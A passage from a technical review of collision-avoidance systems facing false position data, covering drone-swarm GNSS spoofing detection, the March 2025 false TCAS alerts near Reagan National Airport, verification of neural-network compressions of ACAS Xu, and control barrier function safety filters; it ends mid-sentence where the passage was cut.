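Detecting the shift requires information other than the drones' relative positions. Park and Yoo gave some drones a camera that located them by landmarks on the ground. One drone with a trustworthy independent position is enough to reveal a common shift, but recovering every drone's position takes at least three such drones that are not in a straight line. The program first works out the swarm's shape from the measured distances, then uses the independently located drones to place that shape on the map.

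In a simulation of eight drones running real autopilot software, gradual position spoofing moved the swarm about 10 metres without triggering the autopilots' built-in alarms. Using simulated independent positions for four drones, a program located the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres. The method tolerated false information from a quarter of the independent sources, but not from half.

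Motion sensors offer another way to detect the shift. A separate program compared each drone's satellite readings with the motion its autopilot predicted. It detected the shift in all 20 attacked flights at each speed tested, but gave a false alarm in one of ten normal flights. Ten flights are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. This method can show that something is wrong but does not give the swarm's true position.

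Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, detect spoofing from the received signals themselves. A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so all the drones receive its signal from almost the same direction. A false transmitter is much closer, so its direction differs slightly from drone to drone. This changes the pattern of arrival times across the swarm, even when the calculated positions preserve the formation.

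In simulations with 16 drones flying straight, the test detected one such attack in 13 to 60% of ten-second periods, depending on the conditions. An earlier check, which compared calculated positions with known distances, detected it in at most 5%. If detections in successive periods were independent, the 13% rate would give a 57% chance of at least one alarm within a minute. When the formation turned and the receivers measured signal frequency very precisely, the test detected the attack in every period.

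After an alarm, the other drones still need an estimate of the spoofed neighbour's true position to avoid it. If they discard its reports without replacing them, their flocking rules will treat the space it occupies as empty. They could calculate its position from several measured distances if enough neighbours are in range.

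## What do false aircraft reports show about a collision-avoidance system in service?

An avoidance rule that works as intended can still give a harmful instruction if it receives a report of an aircraft that is not there. On 1 March 2025, at least eight airliners approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, DC, received such instructions from TCAS II, the version of TCAS that tells crews to climb or descend. According to two members of Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the false reports to government counter-drone equipment. A group of security researchers argues that the data fit a deliberate attack, though the two explanations partly overlap.

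### How TCAS II measures an encounter

TCAS II measures the distance to other aircraft itself. According to a 2011 FAA booklet, it sends a radio query about once a second to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. It calculates the distance from the time each reply takes to arrive. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, taken from that aircraft's altimeter. An antenna estimates the direction, which the software uses mainly to place the traffic on the pilots' display and to rule out aircraft that will pass well to one side.

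TCAS units that also use satellite positions broadcast by other aircraft check those positions with a query every 10 to 60 seconds and do not base alerts on them. The kind of false satellite position that disrupted Yao and colleagues' simulated swarms would therefore be unlikely to trigger a TCAS alert, but a false reply to a query could. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, because that aircraft sends no reply.

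From successive replies, the software calculates the closing speed and the approximate time to closest approach:

time in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots.

Two airliners at cruising altitude, 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, would be 40 seconds from meeting. At that height, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, at 48 seconds. It issues a resolution advisory, which tells them how to manoeuvre, at 35 seconds. These crews would already have the traffic advisory and would receive the resolution advisory in another 5 seconds. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, the thresholds fall to 25 and 15 seconds, which limits unnecessary alerts around airports.

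Both alerts also require the aircraft to be close in altitude or about to be. When two aircraft converge slowly, the calculated time can stay long even at very short range, so TCAS has a distance threshold for each alert as well.

Engineers tested the TCAS logic in millions of simulations, and airlines flew about 6,600 hours with early versions. FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, which is consistent with Kochenderfer and colleagues' simulations. The FAA studies also found that TCAS would cause a few near-collisions and that it depended on other aircraft reporting their altitudes accurately.

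### Opposite manoeuvres and obedient pilots

When two aircraft with TCAS II come into conflict, their units exchange radio messages so that one crew receives an upward advisory and the other a downward one. Robots using ORCA exchange no such messages to confirm that a neighbour will make its share of the avoidance manoeuvre.

If the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS, the software chooses a direction on its own. It picks one that keeps its own aircraft from crossing the other's altitude, if that gives enough separation. It then keeps checking the encounter and can strengthen or reverse the advisory if the other aircraft changes course.

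All this depends on the pilots responding. Under the FAA's *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2011), they should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, even if it takes them off the path air traffic control has cleared. They should never manoeuvre opposite to the system's instruction, as one crew did at Überlingen.

The guidance allows pilots to disregard a resolution advisory when following it would endanger the flight, or when they can definitely see the aircraft that caused it and keep clear. The second exception doesn't help when the reported aircraft is false, because a crew that sees nothing cannot tell whether there is no aircraft or they have missed it. They should therefore still follow the advisory.

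### The advisory of January 2025

Less than six weeks before the Reagan National alerts, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a security warning, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025). It describes two weaknesses that affect versions 7.1 and earlier.

False radio signals can put fake aircraft on a crew's display and may trigger resolution advisories. CISA listed no fix for this weakness. Through a second weakness, someone impersonating a ground station can switch off resolution advisories on aircraft with older transponders, leaving the crew without instructions in a real emergency. Airlines can remove the second weakness by fitting a newer transponder or moving to ACAS X, the successor system.

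The switch-off weakness involves a feature that is not used in US airspace. According to the FAA booklet, ground stations can reduce TCAS's sensitivity, but pilots, controllers and the FAA had not agreed on using this control. CISA rated the severity of the switch-off weakness at 7.1 out of 10, compared with 6.0 for the fake-aircraft weakness.

CISA acknowledged that both weaknesses could be exploited in a laboratory. It judged exploitation elsewhere unlikely because an attack would require very specific conditions, and it had received no reports of public exploitation. Its assessment concerned deliberate attacks and gave little indication of whether other radio equipment might produce similar effects.

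### The morning of 1 March 2025

The alerts at Reagan National began shortly after 6 a.m. local time and continued for three hours. A month earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the airport, killing 67 people.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues (*Unknown Target*, 2026) reconstructed the morning from recorded radio conversations and from the messages that aircraft broadcast automatically during a resolution advisory. Three of the researchers had helped report the weaknesses to CISA. The team found that eight airliners on the approach along the Potomac River received resolution advisories, and three of them broke off their landings.

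The broadcasts consistently described an aircraft above the airliners. Its altitude was 2,300 feet on the standard pressure scale in 106 of the 110 messages and 2,500 feet in the other four, which all came from one airliner. Every valid distance was within one nautical mile, with a median of 370 metres. AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts* quotes one crew as saying "there was something diving straight onto us".

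The pilots never saw the aircraft, although controllers had cleared at least two flights for a visual approach that requires 3 miles of visibility. Controllers had no radar return from it either. The FAA said there was no conflicting traffic.

Published counts differ partly because they measure different things.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Broadcast messages about resolution advisories on 1 March | Longo and colleagues |
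| 8 | Aircraft that received resolution advisories on 1 March | Longo and colleagues |
| 10 | Aircraft that received either kind of alert on 1 March | Longo and colleagues |
| 10 | Resolution advisories in the first week of March, including Coast Guard aircraft | Congressional letter |

One advisory produces many messages, which explains the figure of 110. The two counts of ten probably match by coincidence. The congressional count covers a longer period and includes Coast Guard aircraft, while Longo and colleagues list only airliners. One aircraft can also receive more than one advisory. The count of ten aircraft is itself slightly uncertain, because the radio excerpts in *Unknown Target* include a crew with an eleventh flight number describing two traffic advisories, though that number could be a transcription error.

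The morning was abnormal by any of these counts. Hoag and Sirigu report in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained* that the same area normally has fewer than three resolution advisories a month. Eight in three hours is several hundred times that rate.

### Counter-drone equipment or an attack?

An official explanation emerged at a Senate hearing on 27 March, where Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone technology, and that the Navy had apparently used the same radio band as TCAS despite FAA warnings. FlightGlobal reports that Chris Rocheleau, the acting head of the FAA, confirmed this account when Cruz asked him.

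Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson (2025), the senior Democrats on two committees of the U.S. House of Representatives, wrote in a letter of 14 April that an FAA analysis of radio signals had identified Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site as the cause. The FAA had approved the equipment on condition that it stayed within an agreed band and used filters to protect neighbouring bands. According to the FAA, the Secret Service broke those conditions and did not announce that it was switching the equipment on.

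The Secret Service denied involvement, according to the headline of Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. Larsen and Thompson based their account on an FAA briefing to committee staff, not on a published technical report. They also mentioned a new internal investigation at the Department of Homeland Security. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board had published an explanation.

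Longo and colleagues reached their conclusion by ruling out alternatives. A fault in the airliners was implausible because they all showed the same behaviour, although two manufacturers had built them between 2004 and 2021. A real object hovering in one place would not fit the reported distances. When the researchers drew a circle around each airliner, with the greatest distance it had reported as the radius, the circles had no common point, so the supposed aircraft must have moved along with the traffic.

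A real aircraft doing that should have been visible. A drone would have had to keep pace at about 80 metres per second, hold a constant altitude and carry a transponder. The researchers concluded that a transmitter on the ground had probably sent replies that made a nonexistent aircraft seem close to each airliner. In an independent analysis, Hoag and Sirigu ruled out a known fault in which TCAS mistakes signals from its own aircraft for traffic, but they could not determine from the data whether the intruder was airborne or came from a ground transmitter used for testing or spoofing.

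Longo and colleagues built a transmitter and tested it inside a shielded enclosure to find out whether such replies were possible. It made the false aircraft appear about 1.9 kilometres closer than the transmitter actually was. The test did not involve aircraft in flight or transmission over real distances, so it demonstrates the effect but cannot show what happened at Reagan National.

The researchers also estimated where the signals came from. A program generated many possible transmitter locations and gave more weight to those that fitted the distances and directions in the broadcasts. It discarded many of the directions because about a third were inconsistent with the rest. The best estimate was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, restricted airspace near the approach path.

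Within 40 minutes of the start, after alerts from two airliners, the program had narrowed the source to an area of 4.3 square kilometres, but it gave that area only a 33% chance of containing the transmitter. If the probabilities followed a normal distribution, a 95% area would cover about 32 square kilometres. Longo and colleagues also give P-56B a score of 94.1%, which compares it with the most probable area of the same size and is not the probability that the transmitter was there.

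The location fits the FAA's account, since the Secret Service is legally allowed to operate counter-drone equipment in that area. The two explanations therefore differ more on intent than on source. Longo and colleagues suggest that a counter-drone system might deliberately create false traffic to keep aircraft away from a protected site. They add that a foreign government could place a transmitter there to make US agencies look responsible, but offer no evidence that one did. They concede that locating a transmitter does not show who operated it or why.

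Government equipment is the most likely source, because the FAA's analysis, Rocheleau's confirmation and the location estimate all support this. It is less clear how that equipment produced such orderly replies. The FAA booklet describes the chance of TCAS forming a lasting track from stray replies as extremely remote, which makes accidental interference less plausible. But the booklet refers to transponder replies to other radars and aircraft, and a counter-drone transmitter close to the approach path could behave differently.

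Whatever the intent, the episode suggests that fake aircraft are more than a laboratory problem. Longo and colleagues wrote that CISA was updating its advisory in response to their findings.

### A correct response to a false report

Nothing in the data suggests that TCAS misapplied its rule. It received reports of an aircraft slightly above each airliner and less than a mile away, and it told the crews to descend, which would have been correct if the other aircraft had been real. The millions of earlier simulations tested how well the rule responds to an encounter, not whether the encounter is real, so they could not reveal the problem unless they included false replies of this kind.

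The instruction was harmful because it was given at low altitude. Two crews reported getting their advisories at roughly 1,100 to 1,200 feet, which leaves little room for an unplanned descent. According to the FAA booklet, TCAS does not issue a "descend" instruction below 1,100 feet above the ground, and it changes an existing one to "do not climb" at that height. At the standard descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft drops from 1,200 to 1,100 feet in 4 seconds.

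This limit probably reduced the danger on 1 March. It depends on the aircraft's own radar altimeter, so a false report about another aircraft cannot change it. But it protects only against hitting the ground, and does not prevent aborted landings or show the crew that the traffic is false.

Longo and colleagues warn that repeated false alerts may cause pilots to lose trust in TCAS, and a crew that hesitates after several false alerts may react too late to a real one. Controllers cannot cancel an advisory, even when their radar shows no traffic. Many simultaneous alerts could also overload their radio channels as crews report manoeuvres and ask for new instructions.

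### Where the comparison with robot teams fails

TCAS issues its alerts to a human crew, who control the aircraft. On 1 March, pilots reported what they had seen, and controllers told at least one crew about an alert on the preceding flight. Those conversations gave later crews some reason to suspect a false alarm. A robot normally carries out each command within a fraction of a second, and its neighbours learn of a suspicious report only if the designers provided a way to share it. But the human check on TCAS is weaker than it seems, because pilots train to respond to an alert before they have time to investigate it.

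TCAS is also a backup for air traffic controllers, who keep airliners apart on their planned routes, and a crew may fly for weeks without a resolution advisory. Most of the robots in the earlier studies used their avoidance rules continuously, so a false position could affect every command.

The false inputs also differed, because Yao and colleagues gave a real drone a false position, whereas the airliners at Reagan National reacted to an aircraft that did not exist. The airliners took needless evasive action, but none of the eight collided with anything.

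Airliners usually have more room than robots to manoeuvre needlessly. The FAA expects a typical avoidance manoeuvre to take an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude, and controllers normally keep other traffic farther away than that. A robot in a crowded warehouse may have only a few safe velocities left, and one spoofed neighbour could rule out all of them.

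## What changes when the same avoidance rule is stored in a neural network?

Compressing an avoidance rule into a neural network changes some of the rule's advice, often when the aircraft needs to turn. Researchers compressed the advice table from an early version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, into 45 small networks. They trained the networks to give the same advice as the table, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the network. In random simulations, the final networks were about as safe as the table. However, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found that aircraft controlled by such networks could nearly collide even with perfect sensors, though they did not test the table in the same encounters.

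### From penalties to a table of scores

An ACAS X table holds a score for every advisory in every situation. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the formula that produces these scores in two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

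Here *s* is the present situation and *a* is an advisory. *R* is the immediate reward, which is negative for a near-collision, an alert or a reversal. *T* is the probability that situation *s*′ follows one second later, and the maximum is the best score available in *s*′. The discount factor is again *γ*. All scores start at zero, and the program repeats the update until they settle. The system then issues the advisory with the highest score.

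In the simplified horizontal system, each aircraft turns at its average rate with probability 0.5 and at each extreme with probability 0.25. A danger that arises only when both aircraft turn at one particular extreme therefore has a weight of one sixteenth. The optimisation balances such risks against the penalty for alerts, so it doesn't rule out all near-collisions.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* explains that ACAS Xu also uses the scores in flight to find the advisory with the best weighted total over the possible states in its estimate, and to combine the advice for several nearby aircraft. A compressed version that stores only the best advisory cannot do either calculation this way.

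### Forty-five small networks

In that study, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen started from a table with five scores for each of 120 million situations. It took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers had reduced it by a factor of 180. Older certified flight computers would need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

The researchers first trained one large network, which needed only 2.4 megabytes. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error in a score can change the advice. With an ordinary training method, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. Penalizing errors more heavily when they could change the advice raised this to between 90 and 94%.

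The large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, which was too slow for encounters with up to 30 other aircraft. The researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost and five possible previous advisories. Only one network has to run for each situation, so this approach was slightly faster than the table.

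Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen then compared the lookup table and the networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The results table shows the number of near-collisions per 10 million encounters, converted from probabilities.

| Version | Near-collisions per 10 million | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
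| First 45 networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Final 45 networks | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table, partly because of a sudden jump in the table's scores. The table penalizes ending an alert while the aircraft are still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The full penalty applies as soon as the predicted distance drops below that threshold, but a network is a continuous function and can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a hand-written formula. They also trained the networks to match the table's advice after the designers' final adjustments.

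The final networks had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table, although a difference of 21 in about 1,500 could easily be chance. They also reversed their advice more often.

A network can match the ACAS Xu table well on average but still disagree with it in critical situations. Boniol and colleagues compared five networks from a widely studied set of 45 with the table, state by state. The networks matched 92 to 99% of the table's "clear of conflict" advisories but only 57 to 70% of its turn advisories. Some mismatches are probably harmless, such as a strong right turn instead of a weak one.

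The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of compression, because some of the disagreement may come from the networks being based on a different version of the table. The table that Boniol and colleagues used has nearly 450 million states and ten values for the time until vertical separation is lost, whereas the networks cover nine. These networks also differ from the ones in the simulation results above, with 50 units per layer instead of the 45 in the 2018 design.

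### Checking one decision at a time

The widely studied networks are now a standard test for programs that prove properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses ten such properties. One requires the network to command a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

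To prove a property, a program must show that no input within the stated ranges breaks it. The ranges contain infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time cannot cover them all. But like the CARRL certificate discussed earlier, each proof applies to only one decision.

Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on the table itself. They first converted it to binary decision diagrams, which reach an advisory through yes-or-no questions and store repeated branches only once. Each diagram replaced a 944-megabyte table with less than 3 megabytes of code and gave exactly the same advisories. Decision diagrams can therefore also make the table small enough, although these omit the scores needed for encounters with several aircraft.

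Four of the ten properties failed for at least one of the five tables. Earlier researchers had proved several of these properties for some of the networks. A network can therefore pass a check because it differs from the table it is supposed to reproduce. The tables' advice also does not always meet engineers' expectations, so a network's agreement with a table is an imperfect measure of safety.

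Even a network that passed all these checks could allow a collision. For example, it might always command a turn when an intruder is ahead, but alternate between left and right so that the aircraft barely changes course. To rule this out, researchers have to analyse the closed loop, including how the aircraft moves after each advisory.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran started from near-collisions and worked backwards to see whether the networks' advice could lead to them. They defined a near-collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. Their program divided near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other.

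For each group, the program assumes an advisory and calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier situations and discards any for which they give a different advisory. It repeats this for each earlier second. If no situations remain, the near-collision cannot happen. If the search reaches a separation of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), which is beyond the system's operating range, it has found a complete path from a normal starting point to a near-collision.

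The program rounds each situation to a grid to limit the number of cases, so a path could exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each candidate path on the original networks without rounding. If the replay was safe, they searched again with a finer grid.

Their assumptions favoured the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Neither sensor errors nor an evasive intruder could therefore have caused any near-collision they found.

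The search usually found one in less than a minute. The table shows the four encounters that Bak and Tran describe. The separations without a turn come from a straight-line calculation using the starting positions and speeds in their paper.

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Smallest separation at the same altitude without a turn (ft) | With the networks' advice (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
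| 140 | 1,113 | About 490 | 309 |
| 114 | 1,100 | About 4,300 | 254 |
| 964 | 1,198 | About 56,000 | 499 |
| 111 | 390 | About 75 | 471 |

In the 140 ft/s encounter, the aircraft were already on course to pass less than 500 feet apart. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the slow aircraft did not get far enough away. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

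The 114 ft/s encounter is more worrying because the networks caused the near-collision. The intruder was approaching from behind and would have passed at a safe distance, but the networks turned the aircraft back into its path.

The 964 ft/s aircraft and its intruder started at different altitudes, 75 seconds from losing vertical separation. If both had flown straight, they would have passed each other and been far apart by then. The networks' long right turn instead brought them together, to a final separation just below the 500-foot limit.

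Against the slowest intruder, the networks commanded a left turn for 86 seconds, then switched to a strong right turn about 16 seconds before the near-collision. The switch happened as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to a network. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near-collision. A table can avoid the problem by storing the same scores for both angles, whereas a network has to learn that they are equivalent.

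Random simulation found far fewer of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at the same altitude and found about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters. In another 150 million encounters with changing vertical separation, they found about seven near-collisions. The aircraft's own speed was no higher than 343 ft/s in any of these seven, while the backward search had found a near-collision at 964 ft/s.

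The backward search proved that the networks could not cause a near-collision at own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s if their inputs were rounded to the grid. The proof took about 32 minutes.

Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so their results do not show that compression caused the near-collisions. The original table also allows some risk and might have produced the same advice in some of these encounters. The failure at the bearing jump is the one most likely to come from the network. Researchers could test whether compression was the cause by running the table from the same four starting positions, though the results would still apply to an early prototype and not to a certified system.

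Proving a table safe is difficult too. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) reports that the core ACAS X table has 29,212,664 regions, which give at least half a trillion cases to consider. The paper therefore calculates the regions where advisories are safe instead of checking the table directly. Its method also allows the intruder to manoeuvre, unlike earlier proofs that assumed it flew straight.

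### Proofs for simplified systems

Under narrower conditions, researchers have proved that networks avoid near-collisions. Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. The HorizontalCAS networks matched the table's advice 97.9% of the time, and the VerticalCAS networks matched it 94.9% of the time.

The proof works forwards in one-second steps. A program divides the possible situations into small cells and finds every advisory that the networks could issue in each cell. It treats each of these advisories as possible anywhere in the cell, then calculates which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. It repeats this until it finds no new cells or reaches a near-collision. This method can prove a system safe, but because it includes some paths that could never happen, a failed proof does not mean that a near-collision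 is possible.

For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer proved a separation of at least 1,046 feet when the aircraft flew at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. The networks therefore did not need to match the table everywhere to be safe. However, the proof assumed exact turn rates and failed when they allowed slight variations. After they retrained the networks on a more cautious table, the proof held with variations of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety for an intruder as fast as the aircraft.

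Bak and Tran also found no near-collisions when they tested the prototype networks at the same two speeds, with inputs rounded to the grid. All the failures they found occurred at other speeds, so the two studies are compatible.

With a three-second delay in the pilot's response, the VerticalCAS networks could keep reversing their advice while the aircraft was still following old instructions, and the closed-loop analysis could not rule out near-collisions. Adding a hand-written rule against repeated reversals restored the proof that near-collisions would not occur.

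Julian and Kochenderfer also allowed for position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, or 1,000 feet when the intruder is 20,000 feet away. They could no longer prove HorizontalCAS safe, because in many cells the networks could issue either a strong left or a strong right turn and might keep reversing. A successful proof would have covered any false position within the 5% limit, whether it came from noise or spoofing. They did not test the table with the same errors, so the result does not show that the networks were more sensitive than the table.

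For other networks, the proofs are only partial. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) proved ACAS Xu networks safe for 90.3% of the possible starting states after about 12 days of computing. The remaining states may also be safe, but this was not proved. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proved some vertical-avoidance networks safe but found that another unsafely advised a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute just after advising a climb at that rate.

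### Adding a table of corrections

Designers can remove a network's known errors by storing the correct advice for each one in a small table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such systems at the German Aerospace Center, using HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the trained networks on every point in the original tables and recorded each point where the advice differed. In flight, the program would check this correction table first and use the network only if it found no entry.

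The networks in the best designs reproduced at least 97% of the original entries. The table shows the final sizes and the number of corrections, which is calculated from the average match.

| System | Points in the original table | Match by networks alone | Corrections needed | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 2.15 million | 99.65% | About 7,500 | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | About 814,000 | 222.83 MiB |

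A less accurate network would need more corrections, which would make the combined system larger, but its advice would still match the original table exactly at the listed points. For VerticalCAS, corrections make up more than 99% of the system's size, although Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB.

Training small networks to pick only the best advisory, instead of reproducing every score, reduced the typical number of corrections at least tenfold. But these networks don't output the original scores, so the system cannot combine scores across several intruders or possible states as ACAS Xu does.

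The tested systems are also much simpler than the real one. In this study's version of HorizontalCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 ft/s. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each of its 40 parts would have about 1.2 billion points if it covered the full ACAS Xu specification, more than 20,000 times as many as in their version. A full system would need a larger correction table, and they do not present the table sizes they report as estimates for certified equipment.

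### Agreement between grid points

Exact agreement means that compression introduces no errors at the points listed in the original table. The corrected network still reproduces any bad advice the table contains.

Aircraft are rarely exactly at a point listed in the original table. Suppose the table lists a turn for an intruder 1,000 feet away and "clear of conflict" for one 2,000 feet away. A network could match both entries but switch advisories at 1,100 feet or at 1,900. It could even command a turn in the wrong direction somewhere in between.

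Christensen and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by rounding each measured state to the nearest listed point before consulting the network or the corrections. In this example, the advice would always change at 1,500 feet. This makes the combined system predictable everywhere, but between listed points its advice is for a slightly different encounter from the real one.

HorizontalCAS lists 41 bearings across a full circle, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. Rounding to the nearest of these could then change an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which would shift its apparent position sideways by nearly 800 feet at a distance of 10,000 feet. A table that uses the nearest entry has the same error, so the error comes from the grid rather than the network.

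Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design that guaranteed agreement with the table throughout continuous regions. Its developers divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used verification programs to check the network across each one. Where the programs could not confirm that the network's possible advisories were consistent with the table, the system kept the table's entries. The developers checked only encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation and flew at fixed speeds.

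### False positions

Neither correcting a network to match its original table nor proving its closed-loop safety protects against a false position. If a false broadcast makes the table give "clear of conflict" on a collision course, a network that matches the table perfectly gives the same answer. A closed-loop proof that assumes accurate positions no longer applies, because the aircraft's true path differs from the one in the proof.

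This matters for Christensen and colleagues' design because they assume that every aircraft carries equipment to broadcast its position. Their guarantee applies only after the system has accepted its inputs. They also expect the pilot to judge whether an advisory is safe before following it, but the pilot can't do this if no advisory arrives.

An attacker who controlled the reported position might be able to choose one where an uncorrected network gives worse advice than the table. A correction table prevents this at the listed points, and throughout the grid if the system rounds its inputs. It does not protect against false positions that also mislead the original table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen compared the table and the networks only with random sensor noise, so their results do not show how much an attacker could gain by exploiting the network's errors.

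## Which protections work for both learned and hand-designed controllers?

A safety filter can protect either a learned policy or a hand-designed planner, because it adjusts the command regardless of how the controller chose it. Checks on the source of a report also work for both, because they happen before the controller runs. But a false position can mislead these protections as well as the controllers, so each protection needs either a limit on the error or a source of information that the attacker cannot falsify.

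### Filtering the controller's commands

A control barrier function, usually written *h*, measures how safe the present state is. It is positive when the robot is inside the safe region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. If a robot must stay at least 1.0 metre from a stationary neighbour, *h* can be the gap between them, in metres, minus 1.0.

To keep *h* from becoming negative, the robot has to approach more slowly as *h* shrinks. The usual condition is

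d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function chosen by the designer, with α(0) = 0. If α(*h*) is simply *h* per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second when the gap is 3.0 metres and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres. At 1.0 metre it has to stop.

A safety filter applies this condition to each command before the vehicle carries it out. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the general form. Let *A*(*x*) be the rate at which *h* would change in state *x* without any command, and let *B*(*x*) be the effect of each part of the command on that rate. If the controller asks for *u*₀, the filter finds the command *u* that minimizes

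|*u* − *u*₀|² subject to *A*(*x*) + *B*(*x*) · *u* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

The filter leaves a command unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. The guarantee is the same whether the requested command *u*₀ comes from ORCA, a flocking rule or a neural network.

The filter can still affect some controllers' performance more than others. Zongo and Wei suspected that their filter disrupted sequences of speed changes their policy had learned.

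The guarantee also requires that a safe command always exists. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so a filter that first intervenes 1.5 metres from an obstacle intervenes too late. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) meets this requirement by giving the vehicle a backup controller, which could simply brake. The program predicts the path the vehicle would follow if the backup took over now. It counts the present state as safe only if that path avoids danger and ends, within a fixed time, in a region where the backup can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely.

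The filter has one condition for each neighbour. Together with the motors' limits, these conditions can rule out every command, as can happen with ORCA's half-planes. Dean and colleagues note that designers often let the filter break a condition in such cases, with a heavy penalty in the minimization. The filter then always produces a command, but the guarantee doesn't hold when it breaks a condition.

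### How false inputs reach the filter

A filter calculates *h* from an estimate of the state, often the same estimate that the controller uses. If the measured gap is 0.6 metres too large, a filter set to stop the robot at 1.0 metre stops it at a true gap of 0.4 metres. The filter also lets the robot approach too fast. At a true gap of 1.5 metres, it permits 1.1 metres per second instead of 0.5.

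The filter meets its condition at every step of this approach, so a log of its calculations would contain no sign of a problem. An ordinary filter therefore does little to protect a controller from incorrect information. It could still prevent a collision caused by the controller's own bad decision, such as one resulting from a training error in a neural network, if the positions were correct.

Like ORCA, the filter has no condition for a neighbour missing from its input, and an invented neighbour makes it restrict the robot's commands unnecessarily.

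### A margin for measurement error

Dean and colleagues tighten the condition to allow for errors in the estimate. Let *x̂* be the estimated state and ε the largest possible distance between it and the true state. Their measurement-robust condition is

*A*(*x̂*) + *B*(*x̂*) · *u* − ε(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + *K*₃|*u*|) ≥ −α(*h*(*x̂*)).

The constants *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ limit how fast *A*, α(*h*) and *B*, respectively, can change with the state. Multiplying each constant by ε gives the most that the measurement error could have changed the corresponding term. A command that meets the condition at the estimated state therefore meets the original condition at the true state.

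In the example, *A* is zero and *B* is constant, so *K*₁ and *K*₃ are zero, and *K*₂ is 1. With ε set to 0.6 metres, the robot stops at a measured gap of 1.6 metres, which leaves a true gap of 1.0 metre in the worst case. This is the same as enlarging the safety radius by 0.6 metres.

The two methods differ when a position error can change the effect of a command. A robot that swerves away from an obstacle's apparent position may move towards the obstacle's actual position. The term with *K*₃ accounts for this by requiring a larger margin for stronger commands.

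A large error bound may leave no suitable barrier function. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, set out the requirement. For a vehicle with no limits on its commands, at least one of two things must be true at every estimated state. Either |*B*|/*K*₃ is at least ε, which means that the vehicle can influence its safety strongly enough despite the error, or

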